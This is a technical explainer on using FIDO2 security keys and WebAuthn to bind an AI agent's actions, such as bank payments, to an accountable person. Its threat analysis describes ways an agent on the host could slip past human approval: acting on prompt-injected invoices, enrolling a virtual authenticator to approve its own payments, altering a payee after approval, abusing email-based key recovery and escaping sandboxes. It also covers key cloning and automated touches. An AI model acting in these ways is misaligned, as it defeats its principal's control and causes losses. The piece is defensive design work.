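# Using FIDO2 security keys to tie an AI agent's actions to an accountable person

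## The attribution problem and what a security key signs

FIDO2 is a pair of open standards for logging in with a cryptographic key instead of a password. A FIDO2 security key is a small device, often a USB stick with a touch-sensitive spot and no screen, that stores such keys and in normal use signs with them only after somebody touches it. People mostly use these devices to protect their logins, but the devices could also tie an AI agent's actions to a person who approved them. An AI agent here is software built on a language model that acts through a person's own accounts, for example by sending payments or publishing code. A service would ask for a touch before a risky action and keep the signature as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on exactly which bytes the device signs.

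Suppose a bookkeeper logs in to her company's bank in the morning and leaves an agent to pay invoices in the open browser window. That afternoon, the agent sends $25,000 to a supplier she has never heard of. The bank's log holds her username, the session identifier, the amount and the payee, just as it would if she had typed in the transfer herself. Nobody at the bank can tell from the log whether the agent mistook text in an invoice for an instruction, or whether she told it to pay and now regrets it.

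*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposal for giving agents their own credentials, lists missing attribution among four recurring failures. A service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from its user's, and no evidence ties a given action to the person who approved it. This happens because agents inherit whatever credentials are available. A coding agent uses the developer's SSH key or an access token in a configuration file, and the bookkeeper's agent uses a browser that is already logged in. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the FIDO standards, described the same gap in April when it announced a working group on agents. It wrote that today's authentication assumes direct human interaction, and that services have no reliable way to verify who authorised an action, under what conditions and with what limits.

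The bank's log runs together three questions that need separate answers.

Banks can already establish fairly well who logged in, and a security key helps them do it better. According to the text introducing *Authentication does not equal authorization* (White, 2026), a passkey, the consumer name for a FIDO2 login credential, "confirms who logged in, not what they intended". Strictly, a passkey confirms only which key was used to log in.

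Attribution means showing someone who was not there which person approved an action. For example, answering "Who allowed this transfer?" requires evidence about a particular action at a particular moment, and the log has none.

Those who might be responsible for the agent's action include the bookkeeper, her employer, the bank and the company that sold the agent. Law and contract determine who is, but a signature can supply a fact that the decision depends on. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, proposes that investigators trace the signature on a harmful act to the token that authorised it, then follow the chain of delegation to a master key and a human principal. It would assign responsibility by key possession and delegation, so a court would not need to determine whether "the same" AI persisted from one moment to the next. However, the scheme depends heavily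 on the link between a key and a person, which is weaker than it looks.

### The parties and the path between them

The *principal* is the person who is to answer for what the agent does, in this case the bookkeeper. The *agent* is the software acting in her account. The *host* is the computer or phone on which the browser or the agent runs. The *authenticator* is the hardware or software that holds the private key and signs; a security key is one that sits outside the host, while a chip inside a laptop can do the same job from within. The *service* is the bank, which holds the account and checks signatures. (The standards call it the relying party.)

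The bank's server sends a signature request over HTTPS to the bank's page in the browser. The page's script passes it to the browser through WebAuthn, the programming interface that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) defines in *Web Authentication* (2026). The browser and operating system then send a shortened version to the security key over USB, NFC or Bluetooth, using the Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP), currently at version 2.3 (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The signed reply returns along the same path.

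So the bank and the key communicate only through the host. If the key has no screen, its owner also has to rely on the host to show what the key is about to sign.

### Enrolment and login

When the bookkeeper enrols her security key at the bank, the device generates a new pair of cryptographic keys for that account. The private key makes signatures and stays in the device; W3C expects that nobody else will ever see it, "not even" the device's owner. The public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them, goes to the bank. Another service gets another pair, so a thief who copies the bank's database obtains nothing that can sign, at the bank or anywhere else. (Some authenticators copy private keys among a user's devices through a cloud account, and some can prove their make and model with a manufacturer's attestation. Both facts matter at enrolment.)

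A login then runs like this:

1. The bank's server generates a *challenge*, a string of random bytes, and sends it to the page. W3C asks for at least 16 bytes, fresh each time, so that nobody can guess the value in advance or reuse an old reply.
2. The browser checks that the page may use the service identifier it asks for, which is a domain name. A page at login.example.com may ask for login.example.com or example.com, but not for com or for m.login.example.com.
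3. The browser writes a short text, the *client data*, containing the challenge and the page's true origin (its scheme, domain and port). It computes the SHA-256 hash of this text, a 32-byte fingerprint, and sends the fingerprint and the service identifier to the security key.
4. The key looks for a credential that it created for exactly that identifier, then blinks and waits for a touch. CTAP requires it to wait at least ten seconds and suggests thirty.
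5. After the touch the key signs and returns an *assertion*, its signed reply to the challenge.
6. The bank's server looks up the public key on file. It checks the signature, the challenge, the origin, the service identifier and the flag that records the touch.

Steps 2 and 3 defeat phishing. A person can mistake a lookalike site for the bank, but the browser reports the address it is connected to, and the key holds no credential for the lookalike. These checks are a very good defence against other websites, but they do not stop the $25,000 transfer, because the agent was working in the bank's genuine page, where they all pass.

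### The signed bytes

In the order W3C gives, with || for joining two strings of bytes end to end, the key computes:

```
signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data || SHA-256(client data))

authenticator data =
    SHA-256(service identifier)    32 bytes
 || flags                           1 byte
 || signature counter               4 bytes
```

For a bank at the made-up address bank.example, the client data would look like this:

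```
{"type":"webauthn.get","challenge":"(the challenge, as text)",
 "origin":"https://bank.example","crossOrigin":false}
```

Without optional extensions, which make it longer, the authenticator data is 37 bytes, and the hash of the client data brings the signed total to 69. Those 69 bytes contain no amount or payee. The service controls only the challenge from one signature to the next, so any scheme for signing a specified action with an ordinary login credential has to use the challenge. The device cannot read the challenge because it receives only a hash of the client data and cannot recover the text from it.

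The counter goes up with each signature. If the bank receives a value that has not risen, two copies of the private key may be in use, though W3C calls this a signal and not proof. Authenticators without a counter leave the field at zero.

Two of the flags matter most. *User presence* records that someone performed a simple physical gesture, typically a touch. *User verification* records that someone passed the authenticator's own PIN or biometric check. For an NFC key with no button, CTAP accepts placing the key on the reader as the gesture, which is valid for one approval within the next two minutes. If a key has no keypad or fingerprint sensor, the person types the PIN on the host, which passes it to the key. Over USB, entering a PIN does not count as presence, so the person must still touch the key.

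CTAP also lets the host request an assertion with the presence test switched off. Browsers use this to check whether a key holds a particular credential without prompting the user. The reply has the presence flag at zero and, if the host has already obtained authorisation with the PIN, the verification flag at one. A signature therefore shows that someone touched the key only if the presence flag is one, and a service that doesn't check the flag will accept a signature made without a touch. W3C requires services to check the presence flag every time, and the verification flag only if they asked for verification.

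### What a valid assertion leaves open

Suppose the bank had asked for a touch at two o'clock, with an ordinary random challenge, and every check had passed. If the device works as specified, the bank then knows that the private key matching the enrolled public key made this signature for this bank, and that the device registered a touch. It also knows the signature is no older than the challenge, since nobody could have predicted the challenge's random bytes. A password login provides no comparable evidence.

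User presence and user verification do not establish which person made the gesture. Anyone's touch satisfies user presence. User verification is better, but W3C states that it does not give the service a concrete identification of the user. It indicates that the same user has come back, and that "same user" may be several people who know one PIN or have each enrolled a fingerprint. The name on the account comes from whatever checks the bank made at enrolment. The FIDO Alliance (2022) warns in its security reference for the FIDO protocols that a key starts out no stronger than the identity-proofing behind its registration.

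They also do not establish what that person saw. A key without a screen blinks the same way for a login as for a payment, and the browser displays any accompanying prompt.

The W3C standard is inconsistent about what an assertion shows of the user's intent. It describes an assertion as the authenticator's statement that the user "has consented to a specific transaction", and gives completing a purchase as an example. It also defines consent as including reading and understanding the prompt. A security key cannot observe whether the user did either, and according to the same document, the authenticator signs over the client data without regard to its contents. An assertion can be described as consent to a specific transaction only if something trustworthy showed the user that transaction before they touched the key.

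In the original case, the bank had even less than this. Its only signature came from the morning's login, and the agent was able to act in the afternoon because of a session token, the cookie that keeps a browser logged in.

### An agent on the host

The guarantees in the FIDO Alliance's security reference assume, among other things, that the user's computing environment and the applications involved "act as trustworthy agents of the user". If malicious code is running there, according to the document, "only very limited guarantees can be made". A malicious client program can request the use of any key in the device for the service that key belongs to. The device will still require its touch or PIN, and although the program cannot supply the touch, it can choose which request the touch approves.

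That assumption was tolerable for ordinary logins because malware was the exception. An agent, however, is software that decides for itself what to do next, and it is on the host by design. Ganesan gives three reasons to distrust agents: they read untrusted text as part of their work, and that text can contain instructions (an attack known as prompt injection); they start other programs whose behaviour their own safeguards do not monitor; and they act faster than anyone can check. Other code on the same machine can also misuse them. In a 2025 attack on Nx, a package that developers install, malicious versions harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, using the AI tools already installed there to search for them. Confining an agent can fail too. Ganesan's list of incidents from 2025 and 2026 includes coding agents escaping their write sandboxes, whose controls ran inside the agent,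 where the contents of a repository could switch them off.

How much an agent could interfere with a signing request depends on how tightly its operator has confined it. An agent that can only click on a page can do less than one with a command line, which may be able to send CTAP messages itself. But W3C warns that malicious code running on the service's own pages could void every guarantee WebAuthn offers, even without control of the operating system.

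If the bookkeeper disputes the $25,000, the argument will be about what the software on her computer did, even if nobody believes her agent was malicious. Evidence that is reliable only if that software worked correctly assumes the point in dispute. A service that wants its signatures to count as evidence therefore has to plan for a hostile host from the start.

### Where the standards stand

WebAuthn Level 3 became a W3C Recommendation, meaning a finished standard, on 25 August 2026. Level 1 dates from March 2019 and Level 2 from April 2021. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, the new level mostly ratifies passkey behaviour that browsers have shipped since 2024. Michael B. Jones, a contributor to the specification, notes on his blog self-issued that Level 3 remains compatible with both earlier levels and works with CTAP 2.2 and 2.3. CTAP 2.3 came out on 26 February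 2026 with no breaking changes, according to *CTAP 2.3* (2026), a guide from the security key maker Yubico. The signed bytes have the same layout as in U2F, a FIDO second-factor protocol that predates all of these versions, and a service can check a signature from an old U2F key by the same procedure.

WebAuthn Level 3 defines no client data field that records whether a person or an agent started the request. The remit of the FIDO Alliance's new working group, which members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired at its launch, includes this distinction. Jones also points to a proposed WebAuthn extension that would let an authenticator sign arbitrary data with a second key associated with the login credential. Without that extension, a service using Level 3 has to work with the challenge.

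## Enrolling a key that belongs to one person and one device

The bank will trace every approval the bookkeeper gives with her security key to one row in its database, which pairs her name with a public key. If somebody else's key is in that row, or if copies of her private key exist elsewhere, the bank can check every signature correctly and still blame the wrong person. A service that uses security keys to attribute actions to a person therefore has to be stricter about enrolment than a website that uses them only to replace passwords.

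### The procedure

In the sample registration flow that W3C gives, the user may already have logged in with "a legacy username and password". If the bank allowed that, anyone who had the bookkeeper's password could enrol a key in her name. A stricter procedure starts with the person:

1. *Identify the person.* A bank employee compares the bookkeeper with her identity document and records who made the check, when and how.
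2. *Request a credential.* The bank's server sends a fresh challenge and a list of the credentials already on the account, so that the same device cannot enrol twice. It sets user verification to "required" and asks for attestation. The defaults are weaker: user verification is only "preferred", so enrolment can succeed without a PIN, and the server receives no attestation.
3. *Create the key.* The bookkeeper enters her PIN and touches the device, which generates the key pair. It returns the public key, an identifier for the credential and a 16-byte number for the device model, the AAGUID.
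4. *Check the attestation statement.* This is typically a signature over the new public key and the challenge, made with a separate private key that the manufacturer installed. A certificate comes with it, and the server traces that certificate to a root it trusts.
5. *Look up the model.* The FIDO Metadata Service is a signed list of authenticator models that the FIDO Alliance publishes. An entry gives the manufacturer's root certificates, the way the device protects its keys, its certification level and any security notices. The bank can turn away models that keep keys in ordinary software.
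6. *Store the result.* The bank files the public key, the model, the flags and the attestation statement under a named principal, along with the record of the identity check. It then asks for one test signature while she is still there.

The bank has to ask for attestation at step 2 because the device supplies it only when it creates a credential. If the bank doesn't ask, the browser may strip out whatever the device sent, and the bank would then have to enrol her again to find out what sort of device holds the key. The lookup at step 5 is worth repeating because, as the FIDO Alliance points out, certification programmes can revoke a device's certification at any time.

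Some employers enrol the key before its user receives it. In one of W3C's examples, an employer mails out a security key that already contains a credential and sends a temporary PIN by another route, such as a text message. A thief would have to intercept both, but whoever prepared the key had both from the start. CTAP partly addresses this by letting an administrator set the key to refuse its PIN until the user changes it. If the temporary PIN fails when the key arrives, somebody may have changed it on the way. The employer should also record the date the employee took over the key, because the administrator could have made any earlier signature.

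### What attestation proves

In ordinary attestation, which W3C calls basic or batch attestation, a batch of devices of the same or a similar model shares one attestation key. This protects privacy. If each device had its own certificate, two websites could compare certificates and discover that they shared a customer. But it also means that the bank learns only the model. The AAGUID doesn't narrow this down, because the FIDO Alliance's *Client to Authenticator Protocol (CTAP)* (2026), a working draft, defines identical values as indicating the same model. If the bookkeeper and a colleague had accidentally swapped keys before enrolling, the bank would have received equally good attestation from both.

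A valid attestation statement shows that a device holding that model's attestation key signed the new public key. The bank then infers from the manufacturer's description of the model that the private key cannot leave the device. This is reasonable, but it depends on the manufacturer's engineering being sound and on the attestation key staying secret.

Some authenticators provide only self attestation, or no attestation at all. In self attestation, the authenticator signs the statement with the credential it has just created, which any program could do. W3C says that in both cases the service has no provenance information on which to base a decision. A service that needs this information can't make the authenticator send it, so it can only refuse to enrol the key.

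*Enterprise attestation* can identify a single unit, because the statement may include uniquely identifying information such as a serial number. The FIDO Alliance intends it for organisations that buy keys directly from a vendor and want to tie registrations to particular devices. CTAP provides two versions:

- **Vendor-facilitated.** The customer gives the vendor a list of services, and the vendor burns the list into the keys. Listed services receive the identifying statement and all others receive ordinary attestation. Nobody can change the list afterwards.
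- **Platform-managed.** The employer's managed computer decides which services may have the identifying statement, and the key supplies it on request. A key may decline to support this and apply its burned-in list instead.

Resetting a key turns off enterprise attestation until someone enables it again. Before a computer outside an enterprise setting requests an enterprise attestation, it should warn the user that the service will be able to identify them uniquely.

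The list of services burned into a key can hold only 16 entries on Yubico's current firmware, up from 2, according to the company's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*. The higher limit applies to the YubiKey 5 and YubiKey Bio lines and to the enterprise edition of the cheaper Security Key line. Yubico's keys certified to the US government's FIPS standard remain on firmware 5.7.4. SecurityInfoWatch's *HID Introduces Enterprise Attestation to Strengthen Passkey Device Trust* reports that HID, another manufacturer, also offers enterprise attestation on its keys and smart cards.

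Sixteen entries are enough for an employer's own login systems, including separate test and production addresses, which is the use Yubico describes. They will not cover every bank, code host and supplier portal where an employee's agent might act. The employer's login system will therefore often be the only service that receives the serial number, and the bank will have to rely on the employer to report it accurately. Someone who bought a key in a shop will normally have only ordinary attestation.

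*WebAuthn Direct Registration for Workforce (WDR4W)*, a document on passkeys for employees, defines enterprise attestation as something that either an authenticator or a credential manager can provide. A credential manager may be just an application, so enterprise attestation does not guarantee that the key is in hardware. The bank should still check the certificate and the model.

Neither kind of attestation identifies the bookkeeper. A serial number can be traced to her only through an inventory entry showing that she received that unit on a certain day, and the cryptography can't correct the entry if it is wrong.

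### Device-bound and synced passkeys

Ideally, the private key exists in one device only. A *device-bound passkey* meets that condition. A *synced passkey* does not: a credential manager copies it among the user's devices through a cloud account. Two bits in the flags byte distinguish them. One, *backup eligible*, is on if the credential may ever be copied, and the other, *backup state*, is on if a backup currently exists. Together with user presence and user verification, they give:

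```
0x01  user present
0x04  user verified
0x08  backup eligible
0x10  backed up now

0x05 = 0x04 + 0x01                  device-bound passkey
0x1D = 0x10 + 0x08 + 0x04 + 0x01    synced passkey
```

The bytes 0x05 and 0x1D both have the bits set for a touch and a successful PIN or biometric check. They differ by 0x18, which is the two backup bits. During enrolment, the bit 0x40 is also set because the reply contains the new public key, so the bank would see 0x45 or 0x5D.

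The authenticator fixes backup eligibility when it creates the credential, but the backup state can change later. A change in the flags byte from 0x0D to 0x1D is therefore normal and means the user has turned on syncing. A change from 0x05 to 0x0D should never happen, and the bank should reject the signature if it does. The bank should also reject 0x15, which would mean that a credential that cannot be backed up has a backup.

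The authenticator reports these bits itself, so a program imitating a security key can also report 0x05. The bank can rely on the flags only if they come with attestation from a model it trusts, and synced passkeys usually have no attestation.

For ordinary logins, a synced passkey is often the better choice. It resists phishing just as well as a device-bound one, and its owner can lose a phone without losing access to every account. W3C uses synced passkeys for its consumer example and device-bound ones for its workforce example. For attribution, though, a synced passkey is a problem because a signature shows only that one of its copies was used, perhaps on a tablet that the bookkeeper's family shares. Anyone who persuades the cloud provider to restore her account may obtain another copy, and the bank won't be notified. The bank's identity check is therefore no more reliable than the account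 recovery process of a company with which it may have no contract.

### Keys that a program can operate

W3C allows authenticators that run entirely in software on a general-purpose computer. The program that holds the key can also set the authenticator's flags, so it can report a touch when nobody was present.

An agent could use a *virtual authenticator* instead of writing such a program. Developers use virtual authenticators to test login pages, and the WebAuthn standard defines commands for creating them in a browser. The test script chooses whether the simulated user consents and passes verification. If an agent could reach those commands and the bank accepted any key, the agent could enrol a virtual authenticator and approve its own payments with both flags set.

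A bank can limit enrollment to security keys by refusing any credential without acceptable attestation. WebAuthn also lets the bank hint to the browser that it expects a security key, but W3C says that hints are not requirements.

A genuine security key can register a touch without a human finger. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes recording a key's electromagnetic signals as it signed. Each signature required a touch, so Kondziela automated the touch with a small relay, soldered to the touch sensor and attached to about 30 centimetres of loose wire. This triggered the sensor reliably. Kondziela later found a factory-test input on the device that would have worked without simulating a finger. Both methods require physical access to the key, which its owner already has. Someone tired of approving an agent's requests could build such a device at home, and the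 bank would keep receiving valid signatures with the presence flag set.

### How enrolment goes wrong

**Someone else enrols a key.** Suppose the bank lets any logged-in user add a security key from the settings page. The agent in the bookkeeper's open session can reach that page, and so can a thief who has stolen her session token. The new key makes valid signatures, which the bank records under her name. The usual signs are a second key added partway through a session, an attestation that is missing or shows a model nobody issued, and a large payment soon afterwards.

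The bank can require a signature from an existing key before it adds another, though a hostile host may disguise that request as a routine login. A waiting period before a new key can approve payments gives the bookkeeper time to object. The bank can alert her with a notice that the agent can't read or delete, such as a letter or a message to a phone it can't access. The identity check matters most for her first key, because she has no older key to sign for it.

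People lose security keys, and a device-bound credential is lost with the device. If the bank then makes recovery easier than enrolment, for example by emailing a reset link, its careful enrolment procedure protects very little, because an attacker will claim to have lost the key. Agents make this worse because many of them read their user's email. An agent with access to the bookkeeper's inbox could request the link, open it and enrol a new key without the old one. The bank's records would show a recovery, a new key and then an unusual action, with no contact between the bank and the customer.

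Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) recommends having both a primary and a backup key, and removing a lost key promptly from every service. Enrolling both keys during one identity check avoids most emergency recoveries. Yubico notes that frequent use helps people notice a missing key sooner. A backup key may sit in a drawer for years, so its owner should check now and then that it is still there. If both keys are lost, the bank should repeat the original identity check before it lets a replacement approve anything.

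If the bookkeeper leaves her key and PIN with a colleague so that invoices get paid while she is on holiday, the colleague's signatures can't be told apart from hers. Other records might show the bank that payments were approved during her leave or from an office she wasn't in, but such signs are easy to explain away. A fingerprint reader makes casual lending harder, unless she has also enrolled the colleague's finger. The better remedy is to give the colleague a separate key and the authority to use it, so that the bookkeeper has no reason to lend hers. Law and contract determine whether she must answer for a payment made with a lent key.

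### Cloned keys and EUCLEAK

In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that many hardware keys, which are supposed to be impossible to copy, were not fully protected against copying. The attack recovered private keys from the Infineon security chip in the YubiKey 5 series by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals as it signed.

The flaw was in ECDSA, the signature algorithm that FIDO devices most commonly use. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and computes two values, *r* and *s*. With *d* for the private key, *h* for the hash of the signed data and *N* for a fixed public number:

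```
s = k⁻¹ (h + r·d)  mod N

which rearranges to

d = r⁻¹ (k·s − h)  mod N
```

Everything on the right of the second line is public except *k*, so anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can compute the private key. The time Infineon's code took to compute *k*⁻¹ varied, and a probe held close to the chip could pick up the variation. The code multiplied *k* by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too small to protect *k*.

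An attacker needed a few minutes with the opened key, and then about 24 hours of computation after giving it back. Roche thought further engineering could bring the computation under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. The oscilloscope Roche used on the YubiKey added about €30,000, though a cheaper one would probably have been enough. Cutting open the plastic case took minutes at most, but an attacker who wanted to return the key unnoticed would also have to repackage it, which Roche did not study. The attacker also needed to know which account to target and, depending on the service, the account's password or the key's PIN. A service can make the attack harder at enrolment by requesting a credential that the device will use only after user verification.

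NinjaLab, Roche's company, says the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for security products. This is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof that nobody can extract a key. Kondziela tried to repeat the work in late 2024 with a home-made probe and captured the relevant signals within two weeks, but ran out of time before recovering a private key.

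Yubico replaced Infineon's code with its own in firmware 5.7, which began shipping in May 2024. Yubico does not allow firmware updates, so older keys remain vulnerable. It rated the problem as moderate and did not offer a replacement programme. Other manufacturers used the same code. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* lists its iShield Key 1 series with firmware before 3.35.0 as affected. NinjaLab advised people to keep using affected keys for logins, since they are still much safer than having no key. Buying new keys seems worth the money if they will be used to approve large payments.

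According to Yubico's advisory, an attacker could also recover an affected device's attestation key and use it to build a fraudulent YubiKey that passed a service's model checks. Devices in the same batch share an attestation key, so the attacker could buy one and take it apart without needing access to a victim's device. A bank that still accepts the affected models can't be sure from attestation alone that a new credential is stored in hardware.

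If the bookkeeper claims that somebody cloned her key, the bank can therefore ask whether the key has the affected firmware, whether anyone has opened its case, and who could have taken it and for how long. The bank can also check the signature counter, which reveals some clones but not others.

Suppose the bank last recorded a count of 40. A thief copies the key without using it to sign anything, then logs in with the clone, which sends 41. When the bookkeeper next uses her own key, it also sends 41, and the bank detects that the count has not risen. Roche expects this check to limit a clone to one use, because the owner's next login would lock the account.

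That is too optimistic if the genuine key's counter is ahead of the bank's record. Suppose the thief makes the key sign 20 times during the measurements, without sending the results to the bank. The key's counter is then at 60, but the bank's record is still at 40. The clone can use any values from 41 to 60, in rising order, and the bank will notice nothing wrong when the bookkeeper next uses her key and it sends 61. Ordinary use can create the same gap if the key has one counter for all services, because each login elsewhere advances it.

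A repeated or lower signature count is a good reason to freeze the account and investigate, although it doesn't show which device is the clone. A steadily rising count is only weak evidence that no clone exists. The counter can't detect a lent key or a second key a thief has enrolled, because both count upwards normally. It also can't detect clones of an authenticator that always reports zero.

### Choosing a device

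The sensible minimum for approving an agent's riskier actions is two security keys of an attested model, both with PINs, enrolled under one identity check. Enterprise attestation is worth adding where an employer issues the keys and keeps a reliable inventory. A device with its own trusted display serves a different purpose, which is to show the person what they are approving.

| Device type | Evidence obtained at enrolment | Cost of loss and recovery |
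|---|---|---|
| Software authenticator without attestation | Some program holds the private key; perhaps no person was involved | Easy to restore from a copy, but a thief's copy leaves nothing missing to notice |
| Synced passkey | Someone with access to one of the copies enrolled it | Low: a new device restores it through the cloud account, as it would for anyone who took over that account |
| Device-bound passkey in a laptop or phone | With attestation, a known model holds the key; the agent may run on the same machine | Losing the machine loses the key; the owner needs a second credential or a new identity check |
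| Security key with ordinary attestation | A device of a known model holds the key, but the service can't tell which unit | The owner falls back on a spare key enrolled earlier, or repeats the identity check |
| Security key with enterprise attestation | One identifiable unit holds the key; the employer's inventory links it to a person | As above, and the employer must also order a suitable replacement and update the inventory |

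## Binding a signature to one action

To tie one of the bookkeeper's signatures to a payment, the bank has to use the challenge. It can write the payment as a short text, hash the text, and send the hash as the challenge instead of random bytes. The key signs as it would for a login, but its signature now depends on the amount and the payee.

Yubico's *Using WebAuthn for Signing* describes this method for documents. Only the service's server software has to change, so the method works with existing browsers and keys. The security company Thales offers a version for payments and official documents. It derives the standard FIDO challenge from the transaction data.

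### From a transfer to a challenge

Suppose the agent submits the $25,000 transfer at two o'clock, through the session the bookkeeper left open. The bank does not pay yet:

1. The server holds the transfer as pending and works out every detail that affects it. If the agent asked to pay "Northgate Supplies", the server looks up the account number.
2. It writes the details as a record in one fixed form, and adds a random value (a *nonce*) and an expiry time.
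3. It stores the exact bytes of the record and computes their SHA-256 hash.
4. It sends the hash to the page as the challenge, lists the credentials the bookkeeper has enrolled, and sets user verification to "required".
5. She enters her PIN and touches the key, and the browser returns the assertion.
6. The server checks the assertion and makes the payment from the stored record.

With made-up account numbers, the record might look like this (the line breaks are only for the page):

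```
{"action":"single transfer","amount":"25000.00","currency":"USD",
 "expires":"2026-12-03T14:05:00Z","from_account":"20417733",
 "nonce":"(16 random bytes, as text)","payee_account":"88120456",
 "payee_name":"Northgate Supplies","principal":"bookkeeper-0173",
 "reference":"invoice 5521"}
```

The signature then depends on the record through two hashes:

```
challenge    = SHA-256(record)                             32 bytes
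client data  = text containing the challenge and the origin
signed bytes = authenticator data || SHA-256(client data)  69 bytes
```

If somebody later changes the amount in the bank's database by a cent, the record's hash will no longer equal the challenge in the signed client data. The altered record would need a new signature. Nobody can recover the record from its hash, so the bank has to keep the record as well as the assertion.

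The action has to be written in a fixed form because changing any byte changes the hash. Two programs can write the same payment with the fields in a different order, or write the amount as 25000 and as 25000.00, and get different hashes. The bank would then reject good approvals. It is more dangerous for two different payments to produce the same hash, because one signature would then fit both. If the bank joined the payee's account number to the amount with no separator, account 4471 with $25,000 and account 44712 with $5,000 would both give 447125000. Named fields with clear separators prevent this.

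Yubico's guide replaces the random challenge with the document's hash and doesn't add a nonce. That may be acceptable for a contract, since signing it twice usually changes nothing, but paying an invoice twice sends the money twice. A nonce also keeps the challenge unpredictable, as W3C requires. The bank must generate the nonce itself, because an agent that supplied it could reuse an old one.

The record should also include the expiry time, so that the server can enforce it by its own clock. W3C's sample code gives a signing request a five-minute timeout, but the browser, which runs on the host, enforces that timeout.

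Each field rules out some other payment that the same signature would otherwise fit:

| Field left out | What else the signature would fit |
|---|---|
| Payee account | $25,000 to anyone. The payee's name is too weak on its own, because the agent may be able to edit the saved payee behind it |
| Amount or currency | A payment of any size to this supplier, or 25,000 in a currency worth more than the dollar |
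| Paying account | The same payment out of the payroll account |
| Action | A standing order for $25,000 every month |
| Reference | Payment of a different invoice from the same supplier |
| Expiry | The same payment next month, after the bookkeeper has assumed that the request failed |
| Nonce | A duplicate that the agent submits within the same second |

For other kinds of agent, the action is usually a tool call, and its arguments matter as much as the payee and amount do in a payment. If a developer approves "run a database command" and the record omits the command's text, the signature covers a deletion as well as a query. Lecture slides from UT Austin warn that "'Approve deployment' is not enough" and give a fuller record for an agent that publishes a makeup quiz, listing the course, the quiz, the student, the opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. With the hash included,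 nobody can swap the questions after approval without changing the record.

### Checking the reply

When the assertion comes back, the server should make seven checks before it pays:

1. *Origin.* The client data must have the type "webauthn.get" and the origin https://bank.example, exactly.
2. *Service identifier.* The first 32 bytes of the authenticator data must equal the SHA-256 hash of "bank.example".
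3. *Challenge.* The server finds the pending record in its own database, hashes it again, and compares the result with the challenge in the client data. It must not hash a record that the browser sends back, because the agent could then supply a record and a challenge that match each other. It also checks that the record has not expired.
4. *Flags.* User presence and user verification must both be on. For the bookkeeper's device-bound key, the whole byte should be 0x05, plus 0x80 if the authenticator data includes extensions.
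5. *Signature.* The server looks up the credential, confirms that it belongs to the principal in the record, and checks the signature with the stored public key. It uses the client data exactly as received, since rewriting the text could change its hash. It then checks the signature counter.
6. *Single use.* The server marks the record as used in one indivisible step, so that if two copies of the assertion arrive together, only one succeeds.
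7. *Match.* The payment about to run must be the one in the record.

Any WebAuthn server should already make the first five checks, apart from deriving the challenge from a record and tying the credential to a named principal. The bank has to implement the last two checks itself, because a general WebAuthn library has no information about payments. Marking the record as used before paying is safer than marking it afterwards. If the system crashes in between, the bank must first find out whether the payment went through, and the bookkeeper may have to touch her key again. If the bank paid first, a crash could let the agent use the same approval twice.

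### Changes between approval and execution

The match check is easy to get wrong. Suppose the server verifies the signature, tells the agent that the bookkeeper has approved, and waits for it to send the transfer again. If the server doesn't check that the second request matches what she approved, the agent can change the payee account. The bank's log will then contain a genuine assertion beside a payment that she never approved. An investigator who has the record can compare it with the payment and detect the change. With a random challenge, the signature would contain nothing to compare with the payment.

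An approved call can also have a different effect by the time it runs, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls *stale consent*. For example, if the agent asks to pay all invoices due today, the bookkeeper might approve the request when there are three, and two more might arrive before the payment runs. An alias can also change to point to another account, or a default setting can fill in an argument that nobody approved. The paper proposes EffectGuard, a wrapper that does a dry run of a risky action so that the user's approval covers its effect. For the bank, this means writing the resolved values into the record and never looking them up again after approval.

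The record can include preconditions, which are facts that must stay true between the touch and the execution. The quiz record from UT Austin contains two: nobody has attempted the quiz, and it is still unpublished. The bank could add that invoice 5521 is unpaid. If a precondition fails, the server should stop and ask for a new approval, even though the signature is valid.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a stricter gate. The gate puts the proposed action into canonical form and checks the evidence for individual fields, because an attacker may have written some of the text the agent read. It records in a ledger that the permission has been used, and only then executes the action. A human signature covers all the fields at once, including an account number the agent copied from a forged invoice. A check on where each field came from could catch that number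 before the bookkeeper sees the request.

### Weng's test of consent integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the general requirement *consent integrity*. A trusted program outside the agent must describe the real action to the person, including the facts that matter for security. The agent must not be able to alter or answer the prompt. No other action may run under the approval. A signed hash helps with this last condition, while the others concern what the person sees.

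Weng built a prototype of about 500 lines of Python that ties each approval to the hash of the exact action. In three test cases, an adversary changed the action after approval, and the prototype refused the changed action each time. It used no security key, but a service could have a key sign the same hash. Weng fairly calls the result a correctness demonstration, since a program that compares hashes properly should refuse any changed action it checks. Three cases provide little evidence about real attacks, and the tests used a stand-in program instead of a live commercial agent.

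A more important assumption is *total mediation*, which Weng did not implement. It means the agent can take consequential actions only through the program that checks approvals. If the agent has another route, it can act without approval.

A bank is well placed to meet this condition because it moves the money itself. But it has to apply the check to every route, including its phone app, bulk payment uploads and any old programming interface that customers still use. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is much harder to confine. If it can run commands directly, a signed approval shows that the developer approved one command but not that the agent ran only that one.

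Shell commands raise a further problem because a hash fixes a command's text but may not fix its effect. The command "python3 deploy.py" has the same hash whatever the file contains. Weng's prototype therefore reads the script as well, and a service could put the file's hash in the record. However, it is generally difficult to work out what a command does. Weng ran the prototype on 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary Unix tools, and it passed 10.0% of them without a warning. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect. A developer may therefore sign a command whose effect neither they nor the software could determine. Bank transfers suit this method much better because a few fields determine what they do.

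### The signing extension in YubiKey 5.8

Deriving the challenge from the action is a workaround, because the resulting signature is still a login assertion, which only software that understands WebAuthn can check. The *signing extension* instead lets a key sign the supplied bytes directly. Lundberg proposed it to the W3C working group in *Add "sign" extension* (2024), and Yubico's firmware 5.8, released in July 2026, includes an early version. Yubico wants the extension in WebAuthn Level 4.

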